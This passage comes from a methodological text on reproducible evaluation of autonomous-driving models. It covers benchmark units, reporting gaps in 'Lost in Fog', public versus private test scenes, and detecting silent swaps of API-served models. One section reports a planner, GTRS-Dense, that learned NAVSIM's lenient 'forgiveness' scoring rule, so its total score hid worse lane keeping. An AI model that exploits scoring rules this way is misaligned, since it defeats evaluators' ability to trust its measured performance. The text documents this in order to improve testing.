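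If researchers publish results for every scenario, readers can make paired comparisons and resample whole logs. If they also publish the models' plans, readers can rescore those plans after someone finds a fault like the one in NAVSIM. Researchers who report confidence intervals need to state what they resampled, because an interval based on frames can be far narrower than one based on logs.

To compare two training methods, Guo and colleagues count a difference only if it has the same sign for every seed, every interval excludes zero, and the difference is larger than the biggest gap between seeds of a single method. Unless researchers write down such a rule before they see the results, they could still choose whichever criterion favours their method.

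### Units and retries in Language2Drive

*Language2Drive*, a benchmark from October 2026, tests whether driving models follow instructions. Its basic unit is a pair of runs that start from the same scene with conflicting instructions, such as to turn left and to go straight. A model that always turned left would succeed in half of these runs but in none of the pairs.

The CARLA part has 64 such units. Each of the two instructions comes in three wordings, which makes 384 runs and 192 pairs per model. Among the six main models, LMDrive completed the most runs (47) but no pairs. Alpamayo 1.5 completed 31 runs and two pairs, so which of these two models looks better depends on whether runs or pairs are counted.

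Rewordings and retries don't count as new units. Failed runs stay in the total, and each record identifies the attempt that counted. The benchmark originally had 128 units, but the paper lists nine as excluded because they need a map that the simulator could not load.

*Language2Drive* also distinguishes three levels of checking. Recomputing the published tables requires only the score files. Recomputing the scores requires the saved plans, the scoring targets and the scoring code. Only a complete rerun requires the sensor data, the weights and the original software. The second level is probably the most useful because it can reveal scoring errors without running the model, but the benchmark keeps the scoring targets private.

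### A completed reporting form

The form below applies these requirements to *Lost in Fog*.

| Item | Stated | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 1,996 clips from the dataset's validation split | Clip identifiers, any exclusions |
| Perturbations | Eight types and strengths, same for all cameras | Code, position in the pipeline, how fog varies with distance |
| Model | Alpamayo R1, 10 billion parameters | Revision of the weights |
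| Decoding | Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.98, seed 42, up to 512 tokens | Whether words and path share random numbers |
| Computing | One A100 with 40 GB, about 60 GPU-hours | Library versions |
| Trials | One per clip and condition | Failed and retried trials |
| Measures | Formulas for ADE and deviation, rule for comparing explanations | Definition of a failed clip |
| Results | Averages, correlations and alarm rates | Results for each clip |
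| Uncertainty | p-values, 95% bootstrap intervals for noise | What the bootstrap resampled |
| Advance rules | At least 100 clips per category | Whether any rule preceded the results |
| Negative results | Six filters without a significant benefit | – |

Top-p limits the model's choice to the most likely words, here those that together have a probability of 98%.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj don't describe their fog in enough detail for others to reproduce the test. They call α a scattering coefficient and give visibilities of about 500 metres for α = 0.3 and 100 metres for α = 0.7. Visibility is inversely proportional to the scattering coefficient, so the second value should be five times the first, but it is only 2.3 times as large. The numbers fit better if α is roughly the share of contrast that an object 50 metres away loses, which would be 26% and 78% at those visibilities. One group might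 reproduce the fog as a uniform gray mask and another as fog that obscures distant objects more than near ones.

The paper reports that 21.4% of clips fail under three or more perturbations, but it doesn't define "fail". This is a smaller gap, but it makes the result impossible to interpret. "Fail" can't mean that the plan moved more than 5 metres, because the published rates imply that the average clip's plan moved that far under 3.5 of the eight conditions. If only 21.4% of clips had done so under three or more conditions, the average could be at most 0.214 × 8 + 0.786 × 2 = 3.3.

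Publishing all 17,964 plans would have taken only about 9 megabytes, at 64 waypoints per plan and four bytes per coordinate. Publishing them along with the plans from the comparison with and without explanations would probably have shown why the paper gives two different ADEs for the same condition.

### Public and private scenarios

Anyone can check a public scenario for mistakes, but developers can also train on it or tune their models to it. The audit by Wei and colleagues is a strong argument for openness, because it depended on public scenes and scoring code.

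A drawback of public scoring code is that developers can train on the scoring rules as well as the scenes. Guo and colleagues regenerated the labels for GTRS-Dense, a planner that learned from NAVSIM's scores for 16,384 candidate plans per scene, which include the forgiveness rule. In 9,982 of the training scenes, the human driver had failed the lane-keeping check, so every candidate was counted as passing it. In half of these scenes, at least 14,391 candidates had failed.

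The researchers then continued training the planner with the original scores, using three seeds. With forgiveness switched off, lane keeping improved by 2.5 to 3.5 points on the test scenes in which the human driver had failed a check. The total EPDMS showed no clear difference, so a developer looking only at the total would have missed the problem.

Private scenarios, such as the hidden scenes of the AlpaSim challenge, make this kind of tuning harder, but outsiders can't check them for wrong labels or for clips that also appear in training data. *Language2Drive* publishes the inputs and instructions but keeps the scoring targets private. It also records checksums of the private files, which can later show whether anyone has changed them.

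It seems best to use a public set of scenes for checking results and a private set for ranking models, and to publish the private set once a new one replaces it. A model that scores lower on the private set may have been tuned to the public one, or the private scenes may be harder. Testing a planner that holds its speed and heading on both sets can help distinguish the two, because nobody has tuned it to either set. If it loses about as many points on the private set as the model does, the private scenes are probably harder.

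### Models behind an interface

General-purpose models like those in DrivingBench usually run on the provider's computers, and the tester sees only their answers. A provider could replace such a model with a cheaper one without telling anyone. *Betting against the simulator* (2026) develops statistical tests that detect such a substitution from the model's answers. In five scenarios, a test prepared in advance did so after 23 to 50 queries. Any such test requires knowing how the genuine model answers, which is harder to establish if its weights are secret.

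An announced update can also change the results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compared the grades that two fixed versions of a GPT model gave to the same 220 items. The average grade shifted by 0.735 standard deviations between versions. The study also repeated calls to the same version to separate the effect of the update from random variation.

If the provider updates the model after a tester runs the clean images but before the tester runs the foggy ones, the effect of the update will look like an effect of fog. Alternating between clean and foggy trials avoids most of this problem, and repeating some clean trials at the end can reveal a change in the model. The tester should record the exact version name and the date of every trial, and save every answer. After the provider retires a version, nobody can rerun the test, but others can still rescore the saved answers.

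### Failed experiments

Priyadershi and Frtunikj published the results for all six of their image filters, which is useful because a correction for multiple tests has to include the failed tests.

KE:SAI published a log of more than 50 experiments with its small driving model, including the ones that failed. It also released the code and weights, and trained the model only on public data. According to KE:SAI, NVIDIA released Alpamayo 1's weights and inference code but not the training recipe or the 80,000 hours of training data. Outsiders can therefore test Alpamayo 1 in fog but can't check whether a test clip was in the training data.

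### Safety standards

Test results can also serve as evidence that a car is safe. Two standards relevant to driving models are ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), and ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. According to Priyadershi and Frtunikj, ISO 21448 requires robustness across a car's operational design domain, the set of conditions it is meant to drive in. They say a SOTIF analysis should also find systems that work well in normal conditions but get worse without warning outside that domain.

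A test report therefore has to specify which perturbations lie inside the domain. *Lost in Fog* doesn't define a domain for Alpamayo 1, so engineers could use its results to decide how much fog to allow, but not to show that the model meets a requirement. Priyadershi and Frtunikj point to a different gap for ISO/PAS 8800, namely that the link they found between explanations and paths is only a correlation.
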